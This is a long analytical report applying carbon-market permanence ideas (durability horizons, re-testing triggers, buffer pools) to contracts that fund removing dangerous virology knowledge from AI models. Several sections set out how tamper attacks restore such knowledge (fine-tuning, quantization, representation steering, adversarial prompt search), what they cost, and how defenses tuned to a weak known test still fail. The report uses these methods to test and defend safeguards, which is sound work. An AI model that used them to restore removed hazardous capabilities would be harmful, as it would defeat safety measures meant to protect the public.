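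Nobody has comparable records for a private copy of a model. An outsider can fine-tune it on a rented machine, use it and delete it without the developer or the funder knowing. Somebody may notice if the outsider publishes the modified copy, but the most worrying users have the least reason to publish. A contract that paid out only after a proven reversal would therefore miss most reversals by these users. The tester can instead attack the certified file and measure how easily the knowledge returns. This shows what outsiders could do, but not whether anyone has done it.

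A hosted model is easier to monitor because any fine-tuning happens on the developer's machines. The developer can test each new version and refuse to serve one that fails. An agreement could also adapt CARB's approach to missing reports and count a model as having failed if the developer refuses to let the tester examine it.

The two kinds of loss also differ in whether anyone can repair them. Carbon markets assume that credits are interchangeable, so a ton stored in a different forest can replace a ton that burned. Removing virology knowledge from a second model does not remove it from the copy that has regained it. The developer of a hosted model can withdraw the faulty version and repeat the unlearning, but can't take back answers that users have already received. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but people can keep the old one. They can also share a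 restored model, so one successful attack may be enough to make it available to everyone.

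## Setting a durability horizon

A contract that makes someone liable for reversals also needs an end date for that liability. Durability horizons in carbon markets range from ten years to more than a thousand, depending on what the buyer wants to claim and what the seller can realistically promise.

### How carbon markets choose a number

The most demanding claims require the longest horizon. A company that claims to have canceled the climate effect of the fuel it burns needs storage that lasts about as long as that effect, which Gupton and colleagues put at 1,000 years or more. A company that claims only to have slowed near-term warming or lowered its peak needs storage for much less time. One that only reports supporting a climate project may not need to tie its claim to any temperature goal. Gupton and colleagues say scientists have only begun to work out which storage times serve which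 goals, so buyers with modest claims have little to guide them.

Standard-setters usually ask for far less than 1,000 years. Arcusa and Hagood (2024), in *Definitions and mechanisms for managing durability and reversals in standards and procurers*, reviewed 29 standard-setters and one large buyer. The most common contractual definition of durable storage was 100 years, with a range from 10 to more than 100. Arcusa and Hagood conclude that definitions of durability increasingly exceed what contracts can manage.

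The Climate Action Reserve, a carbon registry, recently chose a commitment period of 40 years, during which a project must monitor its carbon and compensate for any loss (Wu, 2026, *Evolving permanence approach to mitigate carbon offset reversal risk*). The Reserve wanted an obligation that was practical and enforceable but still benefited the climate. Projects may commit for longer, and the rules for some project types may allow less. The registry must disclose when each commitment ends and whether the project will manage the reversal risk afterward.

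The 1,000-year figure comes from the buyer's claim, and the 40-year figure comes from what a registry thinks it can enforce. Gupton and colleagues point out that buyers whose claims outlast the guaranteed period must cover the rest themselves. A company that used a 40-year commitment to cancel fossil emissions would have at least 960 years left to cover.

### The current EU and Science Based Targets rules

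The European Union's voluntary certification framework for carbon removals and carbon farming covers permanent removal, carbon farming and temporary storage in long-lasting products, according to HSF Kramer's *A new EU framework for carbon removals and carbon farming*. Permanent means several centuries. Thommessen's *New EU certification framework for permanent carbon removals takes effect* reports that the detailed rules for permanent removal took effect on May 7, 2026. They cover carbon dioxide captured from the air or from processes that use biomass, as well as biochar, a charcoal-like material made by heating biomass.

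Nobody could credibly sign a contract lasting several centuries, and the EU relies mostly on the storage method instead. The European Commission (2026) requires captured carbon dioxide to go into geological sites permitted under a 2009 directive, which already settles who is liable for leaks. Biochar qualifies because a measurable fraction of it should stay stable for at least several centuries.

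The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a charity that sets standards for corporate climate targets, also sorts removals by how they store carbon. It published its new standard on June 11, 2026. The standard takes effect on January 31, 2027, and companies may use the old criteria for a year after that, according to SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0 Main Changes Document* (2026).

Under SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* (2026), a company that reaches its net-zero year must match its remaining emissions of long-lived gases, such as carbon dioxide, with long-lived removals. Large companies would start earlier. One that emitted a million tons of carbon dioxide in 2035 would have to support 10,000 tons of removals, at least 1,000 of them long-lived. The share of emissions matched by removals and the share of those removals that must be long-lived would both rise to 100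 percent by the net-zero year. SBTi calls the 2035 requirement illustrative and plans to review it in the next major version.

WBCSD's *What the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2 means for businesses* interprets "long-lived" as centuries or longer and notes that most nature-based removals currently count as short-lived. That could change, as SBTi intends to call for evidence on whether contracts, finance or stewardship can make shorter-lived storage equivalent to long-lived.

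### Permanent or not, or a matter of degree

The planned call for evidence takes up an old dispute in which one side wants a simple label of permanent or not permanent. An earlier draft of the SBTi standard would have let companies use non-durable removals against fossil emissions. The NewClimate Institute objected that this was inconsistent with the science, because leftover fossil emissions require durable storage. A label is also easy to check, and it stops sellers from passing off a 40-year promise as equal to a 1,000-year one.

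Gupton and colleagues want a continuous measure of durability instead. Some forests and soils have held their carbon for thousands of years, yet the label "impermanent" puts them in the same class as a forest that may burn next decade. Trellis' *Beyond 'permanence'*, an opinion piece for corporate buyers, argues that the label leads to bad policy, because regulators may either exclude affordable forest projects or approve them without making sure the carbon stays stored long enough. Gupton and colleagues insist that their measure would not relax any rule about how long storage should last.

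Trellis cites a second white paper in support, *Contracted Durability*, from the Beyond Alliance, RMI and the American Forest Foundation. It describes the two papers as independent, but they are not entirely so. Two of Gupton's co-authors on the first paper work for the American Forest Foundation, and two people from the Beyond Alliance belonged to the first paper's working group. The Nature Conservancy, which co-leads the initiative behind the first paper, also develops carbon projects. These ties don't make the argument wrong, but they make the agreement between the papers weaker evidence than it seems.

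The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because even if a continuous measure describes the credit, any particular claim still needs a minimum, which gives the buyer a yes or a no. Their real disagreement is over whether a chain of short commitments can count as a long one. Suppose a buyer needs 1,000 years and covers them with 25 commitments of 40 years each, which takes 24 renewals. If each renewal has a 95 percent chance of going through, the whole chain has a 29 percent chance of holding. At 99 percent per renewal, that chance rises to 79 percent.

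*Contracted Durability*, as Trellis describes it, requires someone to be liable at every point up to the threshold, and concedes that buffer pools and insurance cannot ensure this on their own. For claims to cancel fossil emissions, the strict side seems to have the better argument until someone demonstrates such a reliable chain of liability. For more modest claims, the continuous measure is more informative for the buyer.

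### What a buyer of unlearning might claim

Both sides accept that the threshold follows from what the buyer wants to claim, and the same applies to unlearning. If the foundation wants to claim that its money kept a new model from helping amateurs with dangerous viruses while nothing comparable was free to download, a horizon of less than a year might be enough. If it wants to claim that the developer's online service gives no such help, the result has to last as long as the service does. A claim that the model will never help anyone would need an unlimited horizon, and no test could support it.

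However, a horizon in years is not enough. Forests lose carbon without anyone trying to release it, but the weights in a file do not change with age. Only the cost of recovering the knowledge changes.

The contract needs to set both a minimum effort required to reverse the unlearning and a period over which that minimum must hold. A promise that unlearning will last three years means little without the minimum, because an attacker with enough money could reverse it on the first day. The period is needed because a test at delivery does not show how much effort an attack will take three years later.

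### Calculating the period

Let *C* be the recovery cost at delivery, *K* the lowest cost the buyer will accept, and *g* the factor by which the cost falls each year. After *t* years, recovery costs *C*/*gᵗ*. Setting this equal to *K* and solving for the time gives

$$T = \frac{\ln(C/K)}{\ln(g)}$$

Suppose the foundation wants recovery to cost at least $10,000 for three years, and the cost falls to a third every year, so *g* = 3. The supplier then has to deliver a model whose recovery costs $10,000 × 3³, or $270,000. That cost falls to $90,000 after one year, $30,000 after two, and $10,000 after three.

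Undoing the filtering in the largest protein model from Maiwald and colleagues cost about $80 in computing. With the same *K* and *g*, the formula gives a horizon of minus 4.4 years, so a safeguard like that fails on the first day.

The value *g* = 3 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The table keeps *K* at $10,000.

| Yearly factor *g* | Period covered if *C* = $270,000 | *C* needed for three years |
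|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 18.1 years | $17,280 |
| 1.5 | 8.1 years | $33,750 |
| 2 | 4.8 years | $80,000 |
| 3 | 3.0 years | $270,000 |
| 5 | 2.0 years | $1.25 million |
| 10 | 1.4 years | $10 million |

Because the horizon depends on the logarithm of the recovery cost, a better safeguard lengthens it slowly. At *g* = 3, a supplier has to triple the recovery cost to add one year, whatever the starting point. A ten-year horizon would need a recovery cost of about $590 million at delivery, and an attacker with that much money would probably do better to train a new model. If costs fall this fast, no supplier could offer anything like a carbon horizon.

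### Why nobody knows the yearly factor

For a fixed set of weights, *g* depends on the price of computing, improvements in recovery methods and access to the right data. The chip prices that Maiwald and colleagues use are snapshots, so they don't show how fast prices fall. Rental prices can rise for a while when chips are scarce.

A reliable price trend would still give only part of *g*. Suppose, for illustration, that the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30 percent a year. If nothing else changes, *g* is 1/0.7, or 1.43, and $270,000 covers 9.2 years. If, each year, better methods also halve the computing an attacker needs, *g* doubles to 2.86 and the period shrinks to 3.1 years.

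Published estimates of pretraining efficiency gains track how fast the computing needed to train a new model to a given standard falls, so they do not measure *g* either. Some of that progress comes from new model designs and better training data, which do not help an attacker whose starting weights are already fixed. An attacker can also benefit from a new fine-tuning technique that does nothing for pretraining. To estimate *g* properly, someone would have to attack the same unlearned models every year with the best methods available, at that year's prices.

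Even then, a smooth yearly rate would be a simplification. A new attack can cut the cost suddenly, as when Łucki and colleagues revised a prompt search that had failed against RMU. A newly published dataset can do the same. Suppose that $250,000 of the $270,000 goes to finding and preparing virology texts and $20,000 to computing. If someone publishes a suitable dataset the day after release, only the $20,000 computing cost remains, and at *g* = 3 it stays above the minimum for about seven and a half months. If the dataset appears a year after release, computing costs about $6,700 by then, and the guarantee fails immediately.

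The parties therefore have to agree on what the recovery cost includes. If it includes the cost of obtaining data, it could fall when someone outside the contract publishes that data. If it covers only computing, assuming the attacker already has the data, the supplier has more control over the result but may only be able to guarantee a low recovery cost, because computing has been cheap in experiments so far.

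A contract could also state *K* in arithmetic operations instead of dollars. The number of operations an attack takes does not change when chips get cheaper. The supplier would then bear the risk that attack methods improve, and the buyer would bear the risk that hardware gets cheaper. That seems fair, since a supplier can work on its unlearning method but cannot control chip prices.

### Separate horizons for hosted and open-weight models

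The minimum cost *K* and the period should both depend on whether the model is hosted or open-weight. With a hosted model, one attacker's success does not automatically give anyone else a restored model, so the foundation could set *K* high enough to deter a typical misuser. For an open-weight model, *K* should be much higher, because it has to deter the most determined person who might publish a restored copy.

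The developer of a hosted model can also repeat or strengthen the unlearning as attacks get cheaper. If the parties re-measure the recovery cost every year and the developer repairs any shortfall, the cost only has to be *K* times *g* at the start of each year, which is $30,000 instead of $270,000 in the example above. A sensible horizon is the whole time the developer serves the model, split into one-year terms. If the developer keeps the weights after retiring the model, the horizon should cover that period too, because somebody could still steal them.

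The period for an open-weight model should start on the day of release, not when the tester signs the certificate, because the model has to contain all its protection on release. At *g* = 3, a six-month delay between the test and the release would reduce a recovery cost of $270,000 to about $156,000.

### Whether protection loses its value when rivals catch up

How long the foundation needs the protection to last also depends on other models. If people can download an equally capable model that still has the virology knowledge, they have little reason to spend money restoring it to this one.

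Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimates how soon this might happen. On its index, which combines many benchmarks, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The lag may be longer for specific skills. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. It also warns that testers often run open models through outside hosting firms, which may make the models look worse than they are.

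These averages best fit a hosted frontier model. For an open-weight model, the relevant time is how long another developer takes to release a similar one, which can be much shorter. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, open-weight models from two Chinese developers, came out 15 days apart in early 2026 and scored 148.2 and 146.6 on the index, a difference well within the margin of error. A model like either one would have had a comparable open rival almost from the start, though a rival matters here only if it still has the virology knowledge.

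The opposing argument is that nobody can recall released weights. The foundation's model will still be on people's computers in ten years, when restoring the removed knowledge may cost almost nothing and better software may make the model more useful. Other developers might also start removing virology knowledge, which would leave an old model with cheap unlearning as the easiest source. If every funder accepted that rivals make removal pointless, nobody would pay for it.

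The permanence of released weights is a strong reason for a long horizon only if nobody releases a comparable model with the knowledge intact. Once someone does, that model also stays available, even if its developer removes the knowledge from later versions, and a restored copy of the foundation's model then adds little danger. The worry about funders giving up is a good reason to pay several developers to remove the knowledge, but it does not make one model's protection valuable for longer.

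The main weakness in the case for a short horizon is that it relies on an index of general ability, which does not show when an open model will match the foundation's model in virology. The longer lag in cyber suggests that the lag in virology could also differ enough to matter. The rival model also has to be about as cheap to run. The foundation could therefore ask a tester to compare the available models directly, and let the guarantee end early if one of them matches its model's virology score from before unlearning. The contract should exclude models released by the same developer, which could otherwise end its own obligation by releasing one.

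For an open-weight model that matches the best closed ones, current estimates suggest a horizon of about one year, which leaves some margin beyond the four to eight months. With *K* = $10,000 and *g* = 3, restoring the removed knowledge would have to cost $30,000 at release. The figure would be about $20,800 for an eight-month horizon and $270,000 for a three-year one. If a comparable open model with the knowledge already exists, the foundation should question whether to pay for durability at all.

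## Re-testing schedule and test design

A multi-year guarantee protects the buyer only if someone tests the model during those years. Carbon programs set inspection intervals in their rules. An unlearning contract can borrow much of their procedure, but their intervals are less suitable for model files than for forests.

### How often carbon programs check

California, for example, requires yearly reports on forest projects and verification at least every six years. The Supervisory Body of the United Nations carbon market under Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement adopted newer rules in October 2025, set out in UNFCCC's *Addressing non-permanence and reversals in mechanism methodologies* (2025). Each approved method for measuring a type of project must set an interval of one to five years between monitoring reports, based on the risk that the carbon escapes. The longer intervals are for projects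 where measurement is expensive or changes appear slowly, as in soil. UNFCCC's July 2026 draft revision keeps the same range.

Some events require a report sooner. UNFCCC's *Elements related to non-permanence and reversals for inclusion in relevant regulatory documents* (2025), which the Supervisory Body agreed to build into its procedures, sets the deadlines. A project must give notice within 30 days of learning of a possible loss. It then has 90 days from the end of the event to report whether a reversal occurred, and 365 days to measure any reversal. An auditor must verify the 90-day report only if it states that no reversal occurred. Every project must also report by March 31 each year on whether any such event took place. If this annual report is still missing 90 days after a reminder, the UN treats every credit the project has ever received as lost through the project's own fault.

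Monitoring usually stops when the guarantee ends, mainly because nobody has a reason to keep paying for it. The project no longer earns new carbon credits, and nobody would have to make up for any loss that monitoring found. UNFCCC's *Addressing non-permanence / reversal* (2025), an earlier draft, noted that many other crediting programs limit the monitoring period. One member of the expert panel that wrote it objected that frequent long-term verification would cost enough to discourage land projects. IETA, an industry association, said the earlier draft would have excluded them altogether. In *Carbon Market Integrity*, the panel's co-chairs, Diagne and Fellermeyer (2025), conceded that long-term monitoring can be demanding but argued that it should stop only when the risk is negligible or someone has fully covered it.

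The adopted rules require monitoring to continue after a project receives its last credits. Each measuring method includes a proposed monitoring period, which the Supervisory Body must approve. After a minimum period, a project can apply to stop monitoring if it shows that the risk of losing more than a small percentage of its credits over the next 100 years is negligible. The standard leaves that percentage to be set later. A project can also stop by canceling as many credits as it ever received, or by transferring its duties to an approved insurer or guarantor.

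### Why a calendar alone suits unlearning badly

A model's weights don't change with age, so repeating the original test on an unchanged file would give the same result, apart from the randomness of fine-tuning. A later test of that file is informative only if it uses recovery methods or data that the first test lacked.

New attacks can appear at any time. The revised prompt search that worked against RMU came out in the same year as RMU. A buyer who re-tested only once a year could have relied on the old certificate for months after the better attack became public.

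The developer of a hosted model may change its weights many times between annual tests, and the certificate would not cover the new versions.

### Four triggers for a test

A contract could therefore require a test on four occasions. The first is delivery, before the buyer accepts the model.

The second trigger for re-testing is any change to the weights, including fine-tuning, quantization and merging in adapters. Fully testing every small update would be too expensive, so the tester could start with a short test that repeats the ten most successful attacks from the last full test. A full test would follow if the recovered share rose by more than an agreed margin. The developer should not serve or release the new version until it has passed.

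The third trigger is a materially new recovery method. The parties need to define this in advance, or they will argue about every new paper. A method could qualify if, in published experiments on a similarly unlearned model, it at least halves the cost of the best attack in the last full test. A new public dataset should also count if the contract includes the price of data in the recovery cost. Anyone could nominate a method, but the tester should decide whether it qualifies. The Article 6.4 deadlines of 30 days for the decision and 90 for the test would work reasonably well. A full year to measure the loss would be too long for a model that people are using.

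The fourth trigger is a maximum interval, in case everyone missed a relevant development. Its length depends on how fast attacks get cheaper. If *K* is the minimum recovery cost, *g* the factor by which the cost falls each year, and Δ the number of years until the next test, the measured cost has to be at least

$$C_{\text{test}} = K \times g^{\Delta}$$

With the earlier illustrative values of *K* = $10,000 and *g* = 3, this gives the same $30,000 as before for yearly tests and $17,300 for tests every six months. It applies only to hosted models, which the developer can repair after a bad result.

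### A sample three-year schedule

The schedule below uses the same values of *K* and *g*. Each dollar figure is the recovery cost the model would need at that test to stay on course.

| Month | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full test before launch ($30,000) | Full test of every file due for release, including quantized copies ($270,000) |
| 6 | No scheduled test | Full test with the latest methods ($156,000) |
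| 12 | Full test ($30,000) | Full test ($90,000) |
| 24 | Full test ($30,000) | Full test ($30,000) |
| 36 | Full test ($30,000 if the service continues) | Final test ($10,000) |
| After a change to the weights | Short test before the new version goes live | Short test before the developer publishes the new version |
| After a materially new method | Full test within 90 days | Full test within 90 days |

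The open-weight model has an extra test at six months because outsiders can start attacking it on the day of release, and because its protection is probably most valuable in the first year. These later tests show whether the guarantee still holds and help the developer decide whether to use the same method on its next model, but the developer cannot repair the copies people already have.

A result below the figure in the table but still above $10,000 is an early warning. For example, if recovery from the open-weight model costs $60,000 at month 12 instead of $90,000, the guarantee still holds, but it will fail around month 32 if the cost keeps falling by two-thirds each year.

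When a changed model does badly on a test, the tester should also run the new attack on the stored copy of the previous version. This shows whether the developer's change or a better attack lowered the recovery cost. Verra, which sets standards for carbon credits, calculates a reversal as the change in a project's total since the last verification, which works because a ton is the same unit both times. Results from successive unlearning tests can't be compared this way because attacks improve between tests.

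The guarantee and the scheduled tests end after month 36. No supplier could use the Article 6.4 exit, since nobody can show that a file will resist a century of new attacks. Outsiders can keep testing an open-weight model at their own expense, but not a hosted one, so the contract for a hosted model should give testers access for as long as the developer serves the model or keeps its weights.

### TamperBench as a model for the test

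*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) is the closest existing template for such a test. It tested 21 open-weight language models, five of which had published defenses, against nine attacks. Two attacks fine-tuned the model on harmless text, and six fine-tuned it on harmful examples, which in one attack were in French. The ninth altered the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing the weights.

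Search software tried 40 combinations of settings for each pair of model and attack, choosing each combination based on earlier results. The ninth attack was an exception because a single run took seven to eight times as much compute as fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues then picked the most harmful result among the trials that reduced the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10 percent. They measured harmfulness from 0 to 1, where a high score means the model complied and gave specific, convincing answers. The worst result was above 0.74 for every model.

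TamperBench tested refusals rather than unlearning, so its attacks mostly had to make models willing to share what they already knew. The 0.74 therefore does not predict how an unlearned model would do. The procedure is still useful for unlearning, but the tester has to measure what the model knows instead of what it is willing to say. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) does this with WMDP questions by counting whichever of the four answer letters the model gives the highest probability as its answer. This method also scores models that would have refused to answer, so a refusal is not mistaken for a lack of knowledge.

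### What the contract should specify

The main measurement should be the held-out relearning test, in which the tester fine-tunes the model on some facts and asks it about others. The test needs many held-out questions to give a precise score. A score of 30 percent has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points with 41 questions, the number in the cyber results from Xiao and colleagues, and about 3 points with 1,000 questions.

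The tester should modify the model in several ways:

- fine-tune all the weights, and separately only a small added set
- fine-tune on related facts, and separately on harmless, unrelated text
- quantize the model
- alter its internal representations while it runs
- search for adversarial prompts

For a hosted model, the pass mark should depend mainly on attacks that use prompts or whatever fine-tuning the developer offers to customers. The other attacks show what a thief could do with the weights.

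For each attack with adjustable settings, testers need to search over those settings. Hossain and colleagues varied the learning rate (the size of each training step) from one millionth to one thousandth, the run length from 16 to 1,024 steps, and the prompt format. An unlearning contract should allow longer runs, since *Deep Ignorance* used up to 10,000 steps. The search should also vary the amount of data. In a separate experiment on one Llama model, increasing the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best harmfulness score from about 0.63 to 0.70.

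Searching for the best settings inflates the score, because the best of many noisy results is partly luck. Suppose a model guesses at random on 41 four-option questions. Its expected score is 25 percent, but if the tester tries 40 settings and the guesses are independent each time, the best score will be around 40 percent. With 1,000 questions, it would be only about 28 percent. Reporting an inflated score would be unfair to the supplier, so the tester should use half of the held-out facts to choose the settings and the other half to measure the result.

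The tester should then repeat the best version of each attack with several random seeds, since even the order of the training data can change the outcome. Five seeds would be a reasonable start. The certificate should report the worst result, not the average, because an attacker needs only one method that works. It should also state how much computing, data and staff time each attack was allowed.

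Finally, the tester should check the model's general ability before and after the attacks. The first check catches suppliers who make a model resistant by damaging it. The published TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but it scored only 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45 percent for the unprotected model. Some of this drop came from answers in the wrong format.

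The check afterward shows whether an attack left a usable model. When Hossain and colleagues removed their 10 percent limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B fell from 59 to 18 percent on MMLU-Pro. Such a model would probably be of little use, but the limit may still favor suppliers of unlearning too much, because someone who only wants virology facts could accept damage to the model's mathematics and use another model for everything else. The certificate should therefore give the worst result both with and without the limit.

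### What thirty failed attacks show

Suppose the tester fixes one attack, runs it 30 times with different random seeds, and never reaches the target accuracy. The 95 percent upper bound on the attack's success rate after *n* failures and no successes is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For *n* = 30, the bound is 9.5 percent. The same reasoning applied to the 500 prompts in the earlier example, but this bound is much looser because there are fewer attempts. Lowering it to 1 percent would take 299 failed attempts in a row.

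A 10 percent bound is weak protection for an open-weight model. If the true success rate were 9.5 percent, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and could then share the restored model.

The formula also requires independent attempts. The 40 trials in TamperBench aren't independent, because the software chose each setting based on earlier results. A tester can apply the formula to repeated runs with fixed settings, but not to the search that found those settings.

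The bound's most important limit is that it covers only attacks like the ones tried. Thirty failures with the original prompt search against RMU would have been no evidence about the revised search that later succeeded. A certificate should therefore list the attacks next to the percentage, and a new attack method should trigger a new test however good the old bound was.

The contract also has to settle who bears the remaining uncertainty. Article 6.4 projects must report the upper end of a 90 percent confidence interval when they measure a reversal, so uncertainty counts against them. A contract could treat the recovered share the same way. The supplier would then benefit from a larger test, because more questions would bring the upper end closer to the best estimate.

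### Sellers who tune to a known test

A supplier who knows the test can prepare for it without making the model much safer. Hossain and colleagues designed a weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2 percent harmful data, and adjusted the settings of two defenses to resist it. In the best case, the harmfulness score after the weak attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. After a full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 for every version of both defenses.

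The obvious response is to make the test strong and keep part of it secret. The contract could state what will be measured, the kinds of attack, the attacker's maximum budget and the pass mark, while the tester withholds the held-out facts, the exact settings and at least one attack. These terms would give suppliers a basis for pricing a test they haven't seen, which they might otherwise object to. A supplier who failed could have a second tester repeat the test.

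Test questions are easier to keep secret for an open-weight model. Nobody can adapt a released file to the questions, so the tester can reuse the same facts in every later test of that file. The developer of a hosted model can tune each new version and read any question sent to its servers, so the tester needs fresh questions for the next version.

### Testers paid by sellers

Projects under Article 6.4 contract their own auditors, and an unlearning supplier might expect to do the same. But a tester who depends on suppliers for work has a reason to search less thoroughly, and a half-hearted search is hard to prove afterward. Even when everyone is honest, developers and outsiders tend to get different results. Hossain and colleagues cite a review in which defense papers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers found that the best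 defenses withstood only several hundred.

The funder should therefore choose the tester and pay a fixed fee that doesn't depend on the result. A smaller conflict remains, because a funder who can recover money after a failure may prefer a tester known for finding failures. A second tester, whom the supplier accepts in advance, could repeat any disputed test. The parties could also change testers after two or three years, so that one firm doesn't miss the same problems for the whole contract.

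An independent tester is of little use without access, so the contract should give the tester the weights, or a way to modify them on the developer's machines. A tester who can only send prompts to a hosted model is in a similar position to the auditors described in a report by critics of the first project to receive Article 6.4 credits, which distributes cookstoves in Myanmar. The critics claim that the auditors could not visit the sites for security reasons and interviewed people remotely instead, according to Down To Earth's *First UN carbon credits under Paris Agreement face scrutiny over Myanmar junta* (2026). Down To Earth's *130 civil society groups urge UN to suspend first carbon credits* (2026) reports that in October 2026 at least 130 organizations asked the UN to suspend those credits, partly because they doubted the verification.

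### Handling restored models

A successful attack on the foundation's model leaves the tester with a model that can answer questions about dangerous viruses. The tester should run the attack on machines without an internet connection, limit who can use the restored model, and delete it once a second person has confirmed the score. The public certificate can include the attack's result and cost but omit its settings, which would help real attackers.

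The test materials need similar care, which is why WMDP uses proxy questions and Dombrowski and colleagues released their more openly harmful questions without answers. Proxy questions make the test somewhat less realistic, but a buyer can accept this because the recovered share depends on whether removed facts return, not on how dangerous they are.

Not restoring the knowledge when testing an open-weight model would leave the first serious test to outsiders, who have no duty to delete what they find. The safety case for not restoring it is stronger for a hosted model, because sending the weights to a tester creates a new opportunity for theft. Testing on the developer's own machines avoids that risk, but the developer may then see the attacks and the questions.

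### Keeping the cost down

Computing is a small expense in re-testing if the individual attacks are cheap. The toolkit from Dombrowski and colleagues can fine-tune models with up to about 300 billion weights on one machine with eight H100 chips. At $4 per chip per hour, renting that machine for 30 days costs about $23,000. A search on the scale of TamperBench takes 321 runs per model. If each run cost $50, as the longest attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models did, the total would be about $16,000.

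New questions can cost more than that. WMDP's questions cost about $55 each, so 1,000 new ones at that rate would cost roughly $55,000. Several funders could share the expense by using the same tester and private collection.

High minimum recovery costs are the most expensive to check, because confirming that an attack with $30,000 of computing fails requires spending $30,000 on at least one attack. Running all 321 attacks at that price would cost $9.6 million. Testers could instead search with short runs and extend only the five most promising to the full budget, for $150,000, although the best settings for a short run may not be the best for a long one. For the $270,000 minimum in the three-year open-weight schedule, five full runs would cost $1.35 million. A one-year guarantee needs only the $30,000 test at release, which is another reason to prefer it for open-weight models.

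Testing a smaller model from the same family would also save money, but it could miss a problem in the larger one. In preliminary experiments by Hossain and colleagues, harmful fine-tuning raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version. Dombrowski and colleagues found that removing safeguards released more dangerous capability in larger models. A small model can help the tester decide which attacks to try first, but the certificate should be based on tests of the model people will use.

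## Buffer pools, insurance and trust funds

If a re-test shows that the removed knowledge has become too easy to recover, someone has to compensate the buyer. Carbon markets mostly cover similar losses with buffer pools, though one large standards body is now trying insurance and funds. Each arrangement relies on assumptions about how losses happen, and several of those assumptions don't hold for unlearned models.

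### How a buffer pool covers a loss

When a standards body issues credits to a project, it withholds some and puts them in the pool. Gupton and colleagues cite estimates that pools hold 10 to 20 percent of the credits that projects generate. Some standards bodies withhold the same percentage from every project, while others set it by a risk assessment. After a fire, the project measures its loss, an auditor checks the figure, and the standards body cancels that many credits from the pool. Buyers keep the credits they bought, although some of those credits are now backed by carbon in a different forest. Pools usually cover only unavoidable reversals.

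Suppose 100 forest projects each earn 10,000 credits and contribute 15 percent of them to a buffer pool. The pool holds 150,000 credits, and the projects can sell the other 850,000. If fires destroy 10 percent of the carbon across the portfolio, the standards body cancels 100,000 pool credits and has 50,000 left. If a drought destroys 30 percent instead, the pool is 150,000 credits short, and only 700,000 tons remain to back the 850,000 credits that buyers hold.

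The pool's chance of running out depends on whether projects fail together. Suppose each project has a 10 percent chance of losing all its carbon, so the expected loss is 100,000 credits. If the losses are independent, the chance that more than 15 of the 100 projects fail is about 4 percent. With 1,000 such projects, the chance that more than 15 percent fail is below one in a million. If a single cause destroys either all the projects or none, the pool has a 10 percent chance of running out however many projects join.

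### California's wildfire losses

California's forest carbon buffer pool is supposed to last for a century. Under the current protocol, projects contribute 2 to 4 percent of their credits for wildfire, 3 percent for disease and insects, 3 percent for other natural disasters, and 1 to 9 percent for financial and management failures. *California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized* (Badgley and colleagues, 2022) estimated that fires had caused losses of 5.7 to 6.8 million credits in less than a decade, equal to 95 to 114 percent of the wildfire share.

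The same study looked at sudden oak death, a disease that kills tanoak trees. Twenty projects had credits for carbon in tanoaks, and the disease alone could use up 82 to 159 percent of the credits set aside for all diseases and insects. The wildfire rates also didn't vary by location, so a forest in upstate New York got the same ratings as one in the arid West.

The researchers had tried to err on the low side, and their estimate for one important project, Colville in Washington State, was too low. *California forest carbon buffer pool update* (Badgley and Cullenward, 2022) reports that the project officially lost 3.18 million tons in a year for which they had estimated 1.81 to 2.39 million. Strong winds that blew down trees may explain part of the difference. The paper also notes that large projects are especially dangerous to the pool, because if a project's carbon falls below its baseline,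 the project ends and the pool has to cover every credit it ever earned. For Colville, that would have taken 15.2 million credits, about half the pool.

Badgley (2024) reports in *California's shrinking buffer pool* that the state's pool peaked at 31.64 million credits in the third quarter of 2023, then lost about 4.38 million in six months. New projects had added only 2.74 million credits in 2022 and 2023 combined. By September 2025, wildfire had consumed almost 40 percent of the pool, twice the share meant to cover wildfire (Badgley, 2025, *California's forest offset program has a reporting problem*).

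More fires followed in 2026. In *The 2026 fire season has officially begun for California forest offset projects*, published in July, Badgley (2026) expected the Opal Mountain project in Oregon to draw over 500,000 credits from the pool, about 2 percent of what remained. Colville was burning again, and he expected its losses to be at least as large. City Journal's *Wildfires Are Burning California's Climate Offsets*, an opinion piece hostile to the program, puts the year's total at nearly 80,000 enrolled acres.

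### How large a pool would have to be

The buffer pool of the largest forest carbon program in the contiguous United States is probably too small by an average factor of 6.3, according to Wu, Badgley and colleagues in *Forest carbon protocols underestimate climate-driven carbon loss risks*. The factor ranges from 2.2 to 8.0, depending on the climate scenario, the severity of disturbances and which stores of carbon they count. Anderegg, a co-author, told Utah Public Radio (2026) that the pool is too small because contributions are too low and many projects are in very risky places. Raising contributions would not be enough by itself, because multiplying a 15 percent contribution by 6.3 gives about 95 percent, which would leave a project almost nothing to sell.

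European figures also vary widely with location. The Joint Research Centre's *On the risk of reversal of carbon farming projects* (2026), written for the EU's certification framework, found that existing schemes for new forests typically withhold 10 to 30 percent of credits. The Centre simulated 500 possible histories of fires, storms and pests for each area and forest type, then calculated the average loss of growth and added a margin for uncertainty. The pool needs 15 to 19 percent of credits where disturbances come more than 30 years apart, and 66 to 77 percent where they come less than 15 years apart. For soil carbon, which a single event rarely destroys, 2 to 6 percent is enough. The forest figures assume that disturbances stay as frequent as they are now and leave out financial risks.

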